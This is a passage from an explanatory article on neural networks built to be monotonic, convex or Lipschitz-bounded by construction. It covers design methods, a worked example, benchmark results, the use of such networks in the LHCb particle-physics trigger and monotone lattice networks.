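# Neural networks that are monotonic, convex or Lipschitz-bounded by construction

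## What does it mean for a neural network to have a property by construction?

A neural network has a property *by construction* if it satisfies that property for every setting of the weights that its architecture allows, so training cannot break it. Monotonic, input-convex and Lipschitz-bounded networks each guarantee a mathematical property in this way. The output of a monotonic network never falls when a chosen input rises. The output of an input-convex network, plotted against its inputs, bends only upwards. The output of a Lipschitz-bounded network changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Engineers use these networks for credit scoring, search ranking and control, and for image classifiers that have to withstand tampering.

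A feed-forward network is a function made of layers that takes a list of numbers as input, such as an applicant's salary, debts and age. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the network's output. A layer with input x computes σ(Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of biases and σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

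Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers on a set of examples. The loss doesn't measure the network's behavior on any other inputs, so the network can behave oddly there. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, trained ordinary networks on six tasks, including credit, income and heart-disease records, and checked common-sense rules such as "a longer loan must not raise the chance of a good credit rating". Depending on the task, the networks broke at least one rule on 7% to 87% of the space of possible inputs. Much of that space is far from any real case, but on held-out test records the share was still 2% to 61%.

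### Monotone, convex, Lipschitz

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, with all the others held fixed, never lowers the output. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of lending, where if two applicants differ only in salary, the one with the higher salary should not get a smaller loan. Often only some inputs have an obvious direction, and a network that is monotone in only those inputs is called partially monotone. Alif and Afrin, for example, set no rule for age in their income task, because income does not consistently rise or fall with age. If the output should fall as an input rises, the designer flips the sign of that input and makes the network monotone in the result.

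Monotonicity in salary constrains the score only when salary changes with all the other inputs held fixed. It can't be tested by picking random pairs of people and counting how often the one with the higher salary gets the lower score, because such pairs differ in other inputs too. Alif and Afrin prove that a strictly increasing function can fail this test on nearly half of the pairs. In their income task, a network that was monotone by construction did no better on the test than an unconstrained one.

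A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points:

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y), for all x and y and every θ between 0 and 1.

An electricity bill is convex in consumption if each further kilowatt-hour costs at least as much as the one before. A convex graph has no separate valleys, so a search that reaches the bottom of a valley has found the lowest point on the graph.

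A function is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The smallest L that works is its Lipschitz constant. For example, if a car never exceeds 100 km/h, its position is a Lipschitz function of time, and two readings half an hour apart cannot differ by more than 50 km. For functions with several inputs, distance is usually measured by Euclidean length. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant equals the greatest length of the gradient (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Any ReLU network with fixed weights has some finite Lipschitz constant. In a network that is Lipschitz-bounded by construction, the designer also chooses an upper limit in advance, and the constant cannot exceed it at any step of training.

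### Four ways to seek a property

The simplest way is a penalty. The designer adds a term to the loss that grows when the network breaks the rule. For a function of one variable that should increase, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, write the new loss as

data loss + ρ · average of max(0, ε − f′(x)),

where the average runs over sampled points x, ε is a small safety margin and ρ sets how much the rule counts against the fit. Once the slope at a point exceeds ε, the penalty there is zero and no longer influences training. Later steps towards a better fit can then push the slope below zero again, and the penalty reacts only after the damage. Wiedemann and colleagues trained such a network 100 times on noisy data, applied the penalty at 200 points, and checked the result at 10,000. Two runs of the 100 came out clean. A network that was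 monotone by construction came out clean in all 100, with a slightly smaller fitting error than the penalised one. The leftover violations were tiny, and the target curve had a deliberately awkward, slightly falling stretch in the middle, so this is a hard case for penalties. But a penalty acts only at the points where someone evaluates it, and retraining without it removes even that.

A constraint on the architecture restricts the weights, for instance to non-negative values. Training can respect the restriction in two ways. Under *projection*, the training program takes an ordinary step and then moves the weights back to the nearest permitted values, which here means setting negative weights to zero. Under *reparameterization*, the network computes each restricted weight from a free number v, as v² or |v|, and training adjusts v without restriction. Either way, the property holds for every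 input, because its proof doesn't depend on any particular input. It also survives retraining on new data, although a network that relies on projection must still be projected during retraining. The property must be proved to hold "for every admissible parameter configuration", the standard that *Structure-Preserving Reconstruction of Convex Lipschitz Functionals on Hilbert Spaces from Finite Samples* (2026) sets for its convex and Lipschitz networks.

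Averaging the weights of two networks that merely happen to be monotone can produce a network that isn't. This matters in federated learning, where several parties train one model without pooling their data and a server repeatedly averages their weights. Alif and Afrin give the functions ReLU(2x) and −3·ReLU(2 − x), neither of which ever decreases. Averaging their weights and biases yields −ReLU(x/2 + 1), which decreases for x > −2. Networks under the sign rule stay monotone through any number of rounds because averages of non-negative weights are non-negative.

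Post-hoc verification leaves training unchanged. A solver takes the trained network and tries to prove the property over a stated range of inputs or find a counterexample. A successful proof covers every input in that range, but only for one set of weights, so retraining the network requires a new proof. Proofs can also take a lot of computation. Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so no method can settle all cases in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Checking the signs of the weights, by contrast, takes one pass through them.

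Alif and Afrin tried these three approaches on the same tasks. Networks with penalties on their slopes and networks that were monotone by construction ranked cases about as accurately as unconstrained ones. They then ran a verifier on 51 rule checks per method. The by-construction networks passed all 51, and the penalised networks passed none. For the most thorough penalty, a search found a real violation in 63% of the checks, and the rest ended without a verdict. Each proof attempt had only 30 seconds, so some of the undecided checks might have passed with more time.

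The remaining option is to correct each prediction at run time. Sivaraman and colleagues replace the network's output f(x) with the largest value that f takes at x or at any input that is lower in the monotone features and equal in the others. If a model prices a three-room house above an otherwise identical four-room one, the correction raises the larger house's price to match. Raising a monotone feature can only add inputs to the set over which the maximum is taken, so the corrected function is monotone for any f. The guarantee therefore covers every input and survives retraining, as long as the correction stays in place. Each prediction requires a solver query, which added a few seconds on a small data set of car fuel economy. Searching the whole network for its worst violation took much longer, at 48 minutes for a single feature. Controllers use a related idea in safety filters, which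 *DiffSlack* (2026) describes as enforcing constraints after the prediction.

### Why rules about single layers are enough

A neural network is a chain of functions, its layers, and the whole network has any one of the three properties if each layer meets simple conditions. A designer can therefore guarantee the property for a network with millions of weights by restricting each layer separately.

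A composition of monotone functions is monotone. If raising x never lowers f(x), and raising f(x) never lowers g(f(x)), then raising x never lowers g(f(x)). A weighted sum with non-negative weights is monotone, and so is ReLU, so any network that stacks these two operations is monotone.

A convex function of a convex function may not be convex. For example, −u is linear in u and therefore convex, and x² is convex, but −x² is not. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, gives the rule that the composition is convex if the outer function is also non-decreasing. At a point between x and y, the inner function lies on or below its chord. A non-decreasing outer function preserves that inequality, and its convexity then puts the composition on or below its own chord. For a ReLU network, this means non-negative weights in every layer except the first. Yang, Anantha Padmanabha and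 colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity*, leave the first layer's weights unconstrained because a linear function of the raw inputs is convex whatever the signs of its weights.

If f stretches distances by at most a factor of L and g by at most a factor of M, then applying f and then g stretches them by at most a factor of LM, so LM bounds the Lipschitz constant of the composition. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does adding a bias, which shifts all points equally. The Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The product of the spectral norms of all layers is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

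All these conditions are sufficient and none is necessary. The function −3·ReLU(2 − x) never decreases, although both of its weights are negative.

### A network with two hidden units

Consider

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), y = h₁ + 0.5·h₂.

Every weight is non-negative, so we know without plotting y that it is monotone in both inputs and convex. The −1 is a bias, so its sign does not affect either property. The first layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and spectral norm 3.618, and the output weights (1, 0.5) have length 1.118. The Lipschitz bound is the product of these two norms, 4.045.

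The true Lipschitz constant is smaller. A ReLU network is linear wherever the set of active units is fixed, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these linear pieces. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses this fact to derive its own bound. With two units, there are four cases. The table lists the slopes of y in x₁ and x₂ for each case, and the length of the vector they form, for the network above and for the same network with −0.5 in place of 0.5.

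| Active units | Slopes, weight 0.5 | Length | Slopes, weight −0.5 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.536 | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.581 |
| h₁ only | (2, 1) | 2.236 | (2, 1) | 2.236 |
| h₂ only | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.581 | (−0.5, −1.5) | 1.581 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The original network has Lipschitz constant 3.536. The bound of 4.045 is higher because it is calculated as if the output layer responded most to the direction that the first layer stretches most, but in this network those directions differ.

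Changing the sign of one weight destroys two of the three properties. With x₁ held at 0, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.3 lowers y from 0 to −0.45, so the network is no longer monotone. At x₂ = −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the outputs are 0, 0 and −0.45. The middle output lies above the chord joining the other two, which passes through −0.225, so the network is no longer convex either. The Lipschitz bound stays at 4.045 because the sign change leaves the weight norms unchanged, but the true constant drops to 2.236. The bound is now almost twice the true constant, and layers designed to preserve length can reduce this gap.

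A negative weight in the first layer can break monotonicity but not convexity. If the 2 in h₁ is changed to −2, for example, y is still convex, but at x₂ = 0 it falls from 1 to 0 as x₁ rises from −1 to −0.5.

Four cases fit in a table, but a layer of 64 units can have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of active and inactive units.

### Restricted languages in critical software

Programmers of safety-critical systems accepted a similar trade-off decades ago, giving up some features of a language to make their code easier to verify. SPARK is a version of the programming language Ada without the features "that defy verification", according to AdaCore's *Introduction* to the language. It forbids backward jumps and side effects in expressions, and it restricts pointers. Tools can prove that code following these rules is free of errors such as division by zero and buffer overflow, according to AdaCore's *Applying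 SPARK in Practice*. *Introduction to Spark* (Jackson, 2023) lists air-traffic management, jet-engine control and railway signalling among its uses. MISRA C similarly restricts the language C. It grew out of 1994 guidelines for vehicle software, which advised considering a restricted subset of a language to "assist verification", according to *The MISRA C Coding Standard* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018).

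Both disciplines give up freedom at the start to turn a hard question about behaviour into an easier one about form, but they differ in two ways. First, a SPARK program is only ready for proof, and someone still has to run the prover, whereas a ReLU network with non-negative weights is already monotone. The second difference favours the programmers, because a language subset restricts how they write a program but hardly limits what the program can compute. A programmer who may not jump backwards, for example, can write a loop instead. *Disciplined Convex Programming*, by Grant, Boyd and Ye, sets out conventions that let software analyse optimization problems automatically, and these too mainly restrict how the user writes a problem. Boyd and colleagues note that the tool CVXPY does not recognise √(1 + x²) as convex when the user types it as a square root, but accepts the same function as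 the length of the vector (1, x).

A ReLU network with non-negative weights is a composition of convex non-decreasing functions, so it is itself convex and non-decreasing. From this, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto conclude in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that such networks cannot approximate every monotone function. For example, they cannot approximate min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off, at any depth or width. A credit score that stops improving above a certain income has this shape.

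## How can a network be built so that its output never falls when an input rises?

The oldest method combines non-negative weights with an activation function that never decreases. Archer and Wang introduced it in 1993 for classification problems where the direction of each input's effect was already known, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). The method is still in use, for example in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which keeps the weights non-negative by squaring unconstrained parameters.

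If the direction of an input's effect is unknown, its first-layer weights may have either sign. An input that should lower the output gets non-positive weights in that layer. All later weights stay non-negative. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) credits Lang with proving in 2005 that this selective version works.

### The convexity trap

With ReLU, the recipe produces only convex functions, so it can fit non-convex ones badly. For example, min(x, 1) equals 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2, so a network within 0.25 of the target at those two points is at most 0.75 at 1, which is at least 0.25 too low. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, fitted x³ between −1 and 1, which is concave for negative x, and found no significant improvement when they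 went from 2 hidden units to 32.

ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot approximate even all monotone convex functions. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that max(x, y) is one they cannot approximate. Raising an input to such a network can switch units on but never off, and each active unit adds a non-negative amount to the slopes. The slope in x therefore cannot fall when y rises, but the slope of max(x, y) in x falls from 1 to 0 when y overtakes x. A lender could not, for example, use such a network to score a couple by the higher of their two incomes.

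Leaving an input free does not avoid the problem, because negative weights in the first layer do not affect convexity.

### Why bounded activations are hard to train

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape that bends first upwards and then downwards. A steep sigmoid is almost a step, and a sum of steps with non-negative weights can closely approximate any rising curve of one variable. With several inputs, this takes more layers, but the network is no longer limited to convex functions.

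Non-negative weights make a sigmoid network hard to train because a sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, and training relies on its slope. In an ordinary network, positive and negative weights partly cancel, so the sums start near zero, where the sigmoid has its largest slope, 0.25. Without that cancellation, the sums can be much larger. Suppose a unit in the second layer receives 100 values near 0.5 through weights that average 0.1. Their sum is 5, and the slope of the sigmoid at 5 is 0.0066. Every further layer of this kind shrinks the training signal again.

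Sartor and colleagues measured the effect on networks with 128 units per layer, averaging over 20 random starts. In sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, the average gradient with respect to the weights fell from 0.0019 with four hidden layers to 0.00099 with ten. ReLU networks with non-negative weights had the opposite problem, and their average gradient grew from 3.54 to 3,311 over the same increase in depth. Choosing the starting weights carefully can reduce both problems, but standard initialization methods assume weights of both signs.

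A second drawback of bounded activations is that if every hidden unit is bounded, the output is too, so the network cannot continue a rising trend far beyond its training data.

### Minimum of maxima

Sill proposed a different escape in 1997. A min-max network sorts linear units into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of these maxima:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ).

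Sill computed the weight of each monotone input as the exponential of an unconstrained number, which makes the weight positive. The weights of other inputs may have any sign. The network takes the maximum of the linear units in each group, then the minimum across groups. Maxima and minima of increasing functions are increasing, so the output never falls when a monotone input rises. Maxima can bend the function upwards and minima can bend it downwards, so the network can approximate min(x, 1) with two groups of one unit each, one close to x and the other close to the constant 1.

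On each example, a single unit supplies the output, and training adjusts only that unit. A unit that never supplies the output on any training example has a gradient of zero, so it keeps its initial weights unless changes to other units make it supply the output. A large network can therefore end up with only a few working units. Runje and Shankaranarayana wrote in 2023 that min-max networks were "very difficult to train and not used in practice".

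Igel's smooth min-max networks (2024) remove the dead units. They replace the maximum with

smax(z) = (1/β) · log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ),

and the minimum with −smax(−z). The slope of smax with respect to zⱼ is exp(βzⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. It is always positive, so the network is still monotone, and every unit receives some training signal. The number β sets how closely smax follows the true maximum, which it exceeds by at most log(n)/β for n units. If two units have values 1 and 0, the lower one receives 27% of the signal at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 10, so a very sharp network nearly brings the old problem back.

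Smoothing also makes the network harder to invert. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) solves for the value u of one input at which the output reaches a target level L. In Sill's version, a unit with weight w and remaining terms a reaches L at (L − a)/w. Taking the smallest of these values within each group, and then the largest of those across groups, gives u for the whole network. The smooth version has no such formula because every unit contributes to the output, so a program has to search for u.

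Several designs from 2026 reuse this idea. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* smooths the maxima and minima with power means, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* passes each maximum through another monotone network before taking the minimum.

### Reflecting the activation

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ordinary layers with sign-constrained weights and change only the activations. From a convex activation ρ, such as ReLU, they build two more and assign a share of each layer's units to each of the three:

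- the original, ρ(z);
- its reflection, −ρ(−z), which bends downwards;
- a bounded version, equal to ρ(z + 1) − ρ(1) for z < 0 and to ρ(1) − ρ(1 − z) otherwise.

For ReLU, the three activation functions are max(z, 0), its reflection min(z, 0), and z clipped to the range from −1 to 1. All three are non-decreasing, so the network is monotone. A single unit with the reflected activation is enough to represent min(x, 1), which equals 1 + min(x − 1, 0).

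A single layer that mixes only the original and its reflection cannot produce a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. From left to right, the slopes of the convex units can only grow and those of the reflected units can only shrink. Because none of these slopes can be negative, a total slope of zero at both ends means it is zero everywhere between them. Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore added the bounded version, and their proof that the network can approximate every continuous monotone function relies on it. Their experiments favoured networks in which most units were unbounded, because these were easier to train.

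Sartor and colleagues show that the bounded version is unnecessary if the layers alternate between ReLU and its reflection. Two layers then produce

max(min(αx, 0) + 1, 0),

which is 0 up to x = −1/α, climbs to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. As α grows, the ramp becomes a step. More generally, the activations have to level off on alternating sides, one layer on the left and the next on the right.

The same alternation appears when every weight is non-positive instead of non-negative. Each layer then reverses the direction of change, and an even number of reversals cancels out. For two layers with weight sizes |W| and |V|,

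−|V| · ρ(−|W|x + b) = |V| · ρ′(|W|x − b), where ρ′(z) = −ρ(−z).

So a pair of non-positive layers with ReLU between them is the same as a pair of non-negative layers with reflected ReLU between them. The function that defeated the original recipe becomes a network with one hidden unit:

min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The hidden unit and the output each have weight −1 and bias 1. At x = 0.4, the hidden unit is 0.6 and the output is 0.4. At x = 3, the hidden unit is 0 and the output is 1.

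Networks with non-positive weights can fail at the start of training. If all the biases are zero and all the inputs are positive, every sum in the first layer is negative, so ReLU turns it into zero and no gradient gets through. If all the inputs are negative, the same thing happens in the second layer.

To avoid this, Sartor and colleagues let the sign of each weight choose the activation. They split the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, with zeros elsewhere, and compute

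W⁺ρ(x) + W⁻ρ(−x) + b.

The first term rises with x. In the second term, ρ(−x) falls as x rises, so multiplying it by negative weights makes the term rise. With ReLU, a positive weight w contributes w · max(x, 0) and a negative one contributes |w| · min(x, 0). Training can therefore move a weight through zero, switching the unit between these two forms, without breaking monotonicity. A layer that outputs x − 1, followed by a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, computes min(x, 1).

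These networks worked with the standard starting weights in PyTorch, a common software library. Their average gradient was 0.010 with four hidden layers and 1.259 with ten, a much narrower range than non-negative ReLU's. Sartor and colleagues also tried to fit x + cos x, a rising curve with repeated flat spots. Non-negative ReLU failed, as the theory predicts. The sigmoid network succeeded but trained more slowly than the switched one, which nearly matched an unconstrained network when the layers were wide.

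The choice of activation is still limited. GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU, dip below zero before they rise, so they are not monotone and would break the guarantee. Leaky ReLU is monotone but does not level off on either side, and whether it is suitable is an open question.

Runje and Shankaranarayana handle free inputs in two ways. The simpler way leaves the weights on free inputs unrestricted in the first layer. The other passes the free inputs through any ordinary network, whose outputs enter the monotone layers alongside the monotone inputs. This preserves monotonicity because those outputs don't change while the free inputs are fixed. The designer can also use a specialised network for, say, an image that accompanies a patient's test results. Sartor and colleagues likewise used separate free and monotone layers in their experiments.

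### Building from the slope

A differentiable function of one variable is non-decreasing exactly when its slope is never negative. Wehenkel and Louppe, in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2019), therefore train a network for the slope and integrate it:

f(x, u) = c(u) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, u) dt, with g > 0.

Here x is the monotone input and u denotes the free inputs, which can enter both g and the offset c without restriction. The network g can have weights of either sign and any activations, as long as its last step makes its output positive. ELU(z) + 1 does this, since it equals z + 1 for positive z and eᶻ otherwise. Training needs the integral's gradient with respect to the weights, which by Leibniz's rule equals the integral of g's gradient.

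Each prediction requires many evaluations of g, because a program approximates the integral numerically. The guarantee applies to the exact integral, but a crude approximation can still fall as x rises. If g(t) = e⁻ᵗ, for example, the exact integral is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which always rises. An approximation that evaluates g only at the midpoint gives x · e^(−x/2), which falls beyond x = 2. Using more evaluation points reduces this risk.

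The method works best with a single monotone input. With several monotone inputs, the designer can sum one integral per input, but the slope in one cannot then depend freely on another. If it did, raising the second input could lower the first integral.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, take an unconstrained direction of change and tilt it. They start with a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, and add a straight line in every input that should be monotone:

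f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ xᵢ, summed over the monotone inputs.

The slope of f in each monotone input lies between 0 and 2λ. The sum doesn't include the free inputs, so their slopes remain between −λ and λ. The network is therefore monotone in the chosen inputs and has bounded sensitivity to every input. The designer can set a different slope limit for each input by rescaling it.

To keep the slopes of g within λ, the training program scales down the weights in each layer whenever the sum of their absolute values in a column is too large. This bounds each input's slope separately. Limiting the Euclidean length of the gradient to λ would also make f monotone, but it would rule out useful functions. For example, f is flat in two inputs only if g has a slope of −λ in both, which gives a gradient of length at least 1.41λ.

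Where the target function is flat, g needs the steepest slope it is allowed, and the choice of activation affects whether it can reach that slope. For min(x, 1) again, with λ = 0.5, g must equal 0.5 − 0.5·|x − 1|, which has slope 0.5 on one side and −0.5 on the other. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, recall that ReLU networks with norm-limited layers cannot fit an absolute value at the full permitted slope, because ReLU discards part of the slope. They instead use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values in small groups of units. Sorting the pair (z, −z) gives (−|z|, |z|), which is an absolute value with its full slope.

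The designer must choose λ in advance, and standard initial weights work less well for these networks, especially when λ is large. Kitouni and colleagues also warn against requiring the output to rise with each of two inputs that always move in opposite directions in the data. The data then contain no example of one rising while the other stays fixed, and the two requirements conflict.

### How the methods compare on benchmarks

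Sartor and colleagues compared nine methods on five data sets. The table gives the results for six of the methods. Higher accuracy and lower error are better.

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Blog Feedback, error (RMSE) | Loan Defaulter, accuracy | Auto MPG, squared error | Heart Disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% | 10.14 | 75% |
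| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 13.34 | 86% |
| Three activations | 69.2% | 0.154 | 65.3% | 8.37 | 89% |
| Residual, λ · Σxᵢ | 69.3% | 0.160 | 65.4% | 7.58 | 90% |
| Activation chosen by weight sign | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |

Lattice networks interpolate between values in a learned table. The networks that choose activations by weight sign came first or tied for first on every task, but several of the leads are tiny. They beat the plain sigmoid network by 0.2 percentage points on COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending, and by the same margin on the loan data. The sigmoid network did well even though its design is said to train badly, probably because these tasks need only a few layers. The difference was clearer on the car data, where the sign-based networks' squared error of 7.34 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 miles per gallon, against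 3.2 for the sigmoid network.

The data sets are old, and all but one are small. COMPAS dates from 2016 and has 6,172 records with 13 features, 4 of them monotone. Auto MPG describes 398 cars, and researchers were already using it in 1993. The heart-disease data go back to 1989. Blog Feedback, from 2014, has 54,270 records, but only 8 of its more than 270 features are monotone, so it mostly tests how a network handles inputs that have no monotonicity constraint. The loan set is the large one, with about half a million records from no later than 2015.

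Results can differ more between experimenters than between methods. Runje and Shankaranarayana report 67.3% accuracy on COMPAS for a network with non-negative weights, while Sartor and colleagues report 69.3% for theirs, a gap ten times the winning margin. Runje and Shankaranarayana also averaged only the best five of ten runs for their own method, which inflates its score. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% on COMPAS with only 37 parameters, so results on this data set probably cannot be used to distinguish between good architectures.

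Monotone architectures don't always give the closest fit. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* compares the monotone architecture of Sartor and colleagues with a sine-activated network trained with a constraint term that stays active even where the network is already monotonic. The sine network fitted the test curve more closely and passed a monotonicity check on a dense grid of points in all ten runs, but it isn't guaranteed to be monotonic between those points.

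### Choosing collisions at CERN

The residual network was developed in particle physics. LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, studies beauty hadrons, particles that contain a beauty quark. The detector records about 30 million proton crossings per second, far too many to store, so a system called the trigger quickly selects which ones to keep and permanently discards the rest. This cuts the data from 4 terabytes to 10 gigabytes per second, according to Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*.

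A beauty hadron typically flies about a centimetre before it decays, and its decay products have high momentum across the beam. The topological trigger, part of the second selection stage, looks for this pattern. It combines two or three tracks that seem to start from a common point away from the collision. One network scores the pairs and another scores the triples. Both have four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units. The network for pairs has nine inputs, and its score must rise with four of them. Three of these measure momentum across the beam, and the fourth measures how clearly the tracks miss the collision point.

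The physicists wanted monotonicity so that the network would not miss undiscovered particles, which might live much longer than a beauty hadron and decay farther from the collision. The training data contain few genuine decays at such distances, but they contain false ones, caused for instance by particles that hit detector material. Kitouni and colleagues found that an unconstrained network learned to reject combinations with very large displacements. This raised its average score on the training simulation but would have discarded the most interesting events. A monotone network cannot reject a combination just because one of the chosen inputs is larger.

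In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) wanted to bound the network's sensitivity because the detector drifts and the simulation is imperfect. A small calibration error should not change the score much. They tried a range of bounds and chose 1.75 for pairs and 2.0 for triples, low enough that changes within the detector's measurement error could not shift the score significantly.

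Kitouni and colleagues also tried a monotone version of boosted decision trees, the kind of model LHCb had used before. It also kept the distant decays, but its boundary between accepted and rejected combinations was jagged, which can distort later measurements. The residual network gave a smooth boundary. In simulation, both monotone models kept a nearly constant share of the wanted particles once lifetimes exceeded a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). This lowered the total efficiency, the share of all wanted decays that the trigger keeps, by a few percent.

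Delaney and colleagues then tested the full network for pairs on a type of simulated decay absent from its training data. Compared with an unconstrained network of the same size, it kept more of the decays far from the collision and about as many of the others. Schulte and colleagues report that, at half the planned output rate, the trigger still kept around 80% of high-momentum decays of another simulated type. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) judges the networks better than the earlier decision trees. All the efficiency figures come from simulation because nobody can count the real decays that a trigger discards.

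The guarantee did not cover lifetime, which is not an input. Delaney and colleagues saw efficiency drop at the largest distances, because a distant decay can look more like background in the unconstrained inputs. The problem grew in the current data-taking period, when the average number of visible collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. Tracks from two separate collisions can now combine to look like one long-lived particle. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) found in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* that the efficiency of the network for pairs fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond at lifetimes above 4 picoseconds.

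They added a penalty to the loss for any unwanted dependence of the score on lifetime. The better of two penalties reduced the fall to about 1.1 points per picosecond for pairs, and from 2.2 to about 0.7 for triples. The final system combines a guarantee for the inputs with a penalty for lifetime, which is not an input to the network.

LHCb has since also begun using Lipschitz-bounded networks in the first selection stage, to identify muons and electrons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a muon network with five layers of width 10, small enough to run on every candidate track. In simulation, the network rejected more false muons than the previous method at moderate and high momentum, and did about equally well at low momentum.

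### The methods side by side

In the table, "one pass" means the computation done by an ordinary network of the same size. Sign constraints apply to the weights on monotone inputs and to the weights in all later layers.

| Method | Constraint | Activation | Training | Cost of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, ReLU | Weights ≥ 0 | ReLU | Gradients grow with depth; only convex functions | One pass |
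| Non-negative, sigmoid | Weights ≥ 0 | Sigmoid or another bounded function | Gradients shrink; sensitive to starting weights | One pass |
| Min-max | Weights ≥ 0 in linear units | Maximum, then minimum | Some units may never change | One pass |
| Smooth min-max | Weights ≥ 0 in linear units | Log-sum-exp | All units change; sharpness needs tuning | One pass, with exponentials |
| Three activations | Weights ≥ 0 | ReLU, its reflection and a bounded version | Easier than sigmoid; designer chooses the split | One pass |
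| Non-positive | Weights ≤ 0, even number of layers | ReLU | Gradients can be zero at the start | One pass |
| Activation chosen by weight sign | None on the weights | ReLU or another function that levels off | Standard starting weights work | Two matrix products per layer, little delay in tests |
| Integral | Slope network > 0 | Any, with a positive last step | Every training step needs numerical integrals | Many passes |
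| Residual | Slopes of g within ±λ | GroupSort | Designer chooses λ; standard starting weights are not ideal | One pass plus a sum |

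## How do lattice networks enforce monotonicity?

A lattice is a table of a function's values at the points of a regular grid, with a rule for filling in the values between them. Old textbooks printed sin(x) at regular steps, and readers estimated the values in between. A lattice does the same for several inputs. The table's values are its parameters, which training fits to the data. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) showed in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* how to make such a function monotone by keeping the table's entries in order.

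Suppose a website scores restaurants by their average star rating, x₁, and their number of reviews, x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest lattice for this has four entries, one for each corner of the square:

| | Lowest rating (x₁ = 0) | Highest rating (x₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reviews (x₂ = 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Most reviews (x₂ = 1) | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Between the corners, the score is a weighted average of the four entries:

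f(x₁, x₂) = 0·(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.4·x₁(1 − x₂) + 0.3·(1 − x₁)x₂ + 1.0·x₁x₂.

The weights add up to 1, and the closer the input is to a corner, the larger that corner's weight. At the centre, each weight is 0.25, so the score is 1.7/4 = 0.425.

### Ordering neighbouring corners

The slope of the score in x₁ is

(1 − x₂)·(0.4 − 0) + x₂·(1.0 − 0.3) = 0.4 + 0.3x₂.

This is a weighted average of two differences, one for each row of the table. If neither difference is negative, the slope cannot be negative anywhere in the square. The converse also holds, because the function equals the table's entries at the corners, so if an entry is smaller than its left-hand neighbour, the function decreases from the left corner to the right. If the 1.0 were replaced by 0.2, for example, the slope would be 0.4 − 0.5x₂, and a better rating would lower the score of every restaurant with x₂ above 0.8.

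Gupta and colleagues prove that a lattice with any number of inputs is monotone in a given input exactly when its entries never fall from one grid point to the next along that input. Unlike sign constraints on a network's weights, this rule excludes no monotone function that the lattice could otherwise represent. A designer can also apply it to only some of the inputs.

### Too many corners

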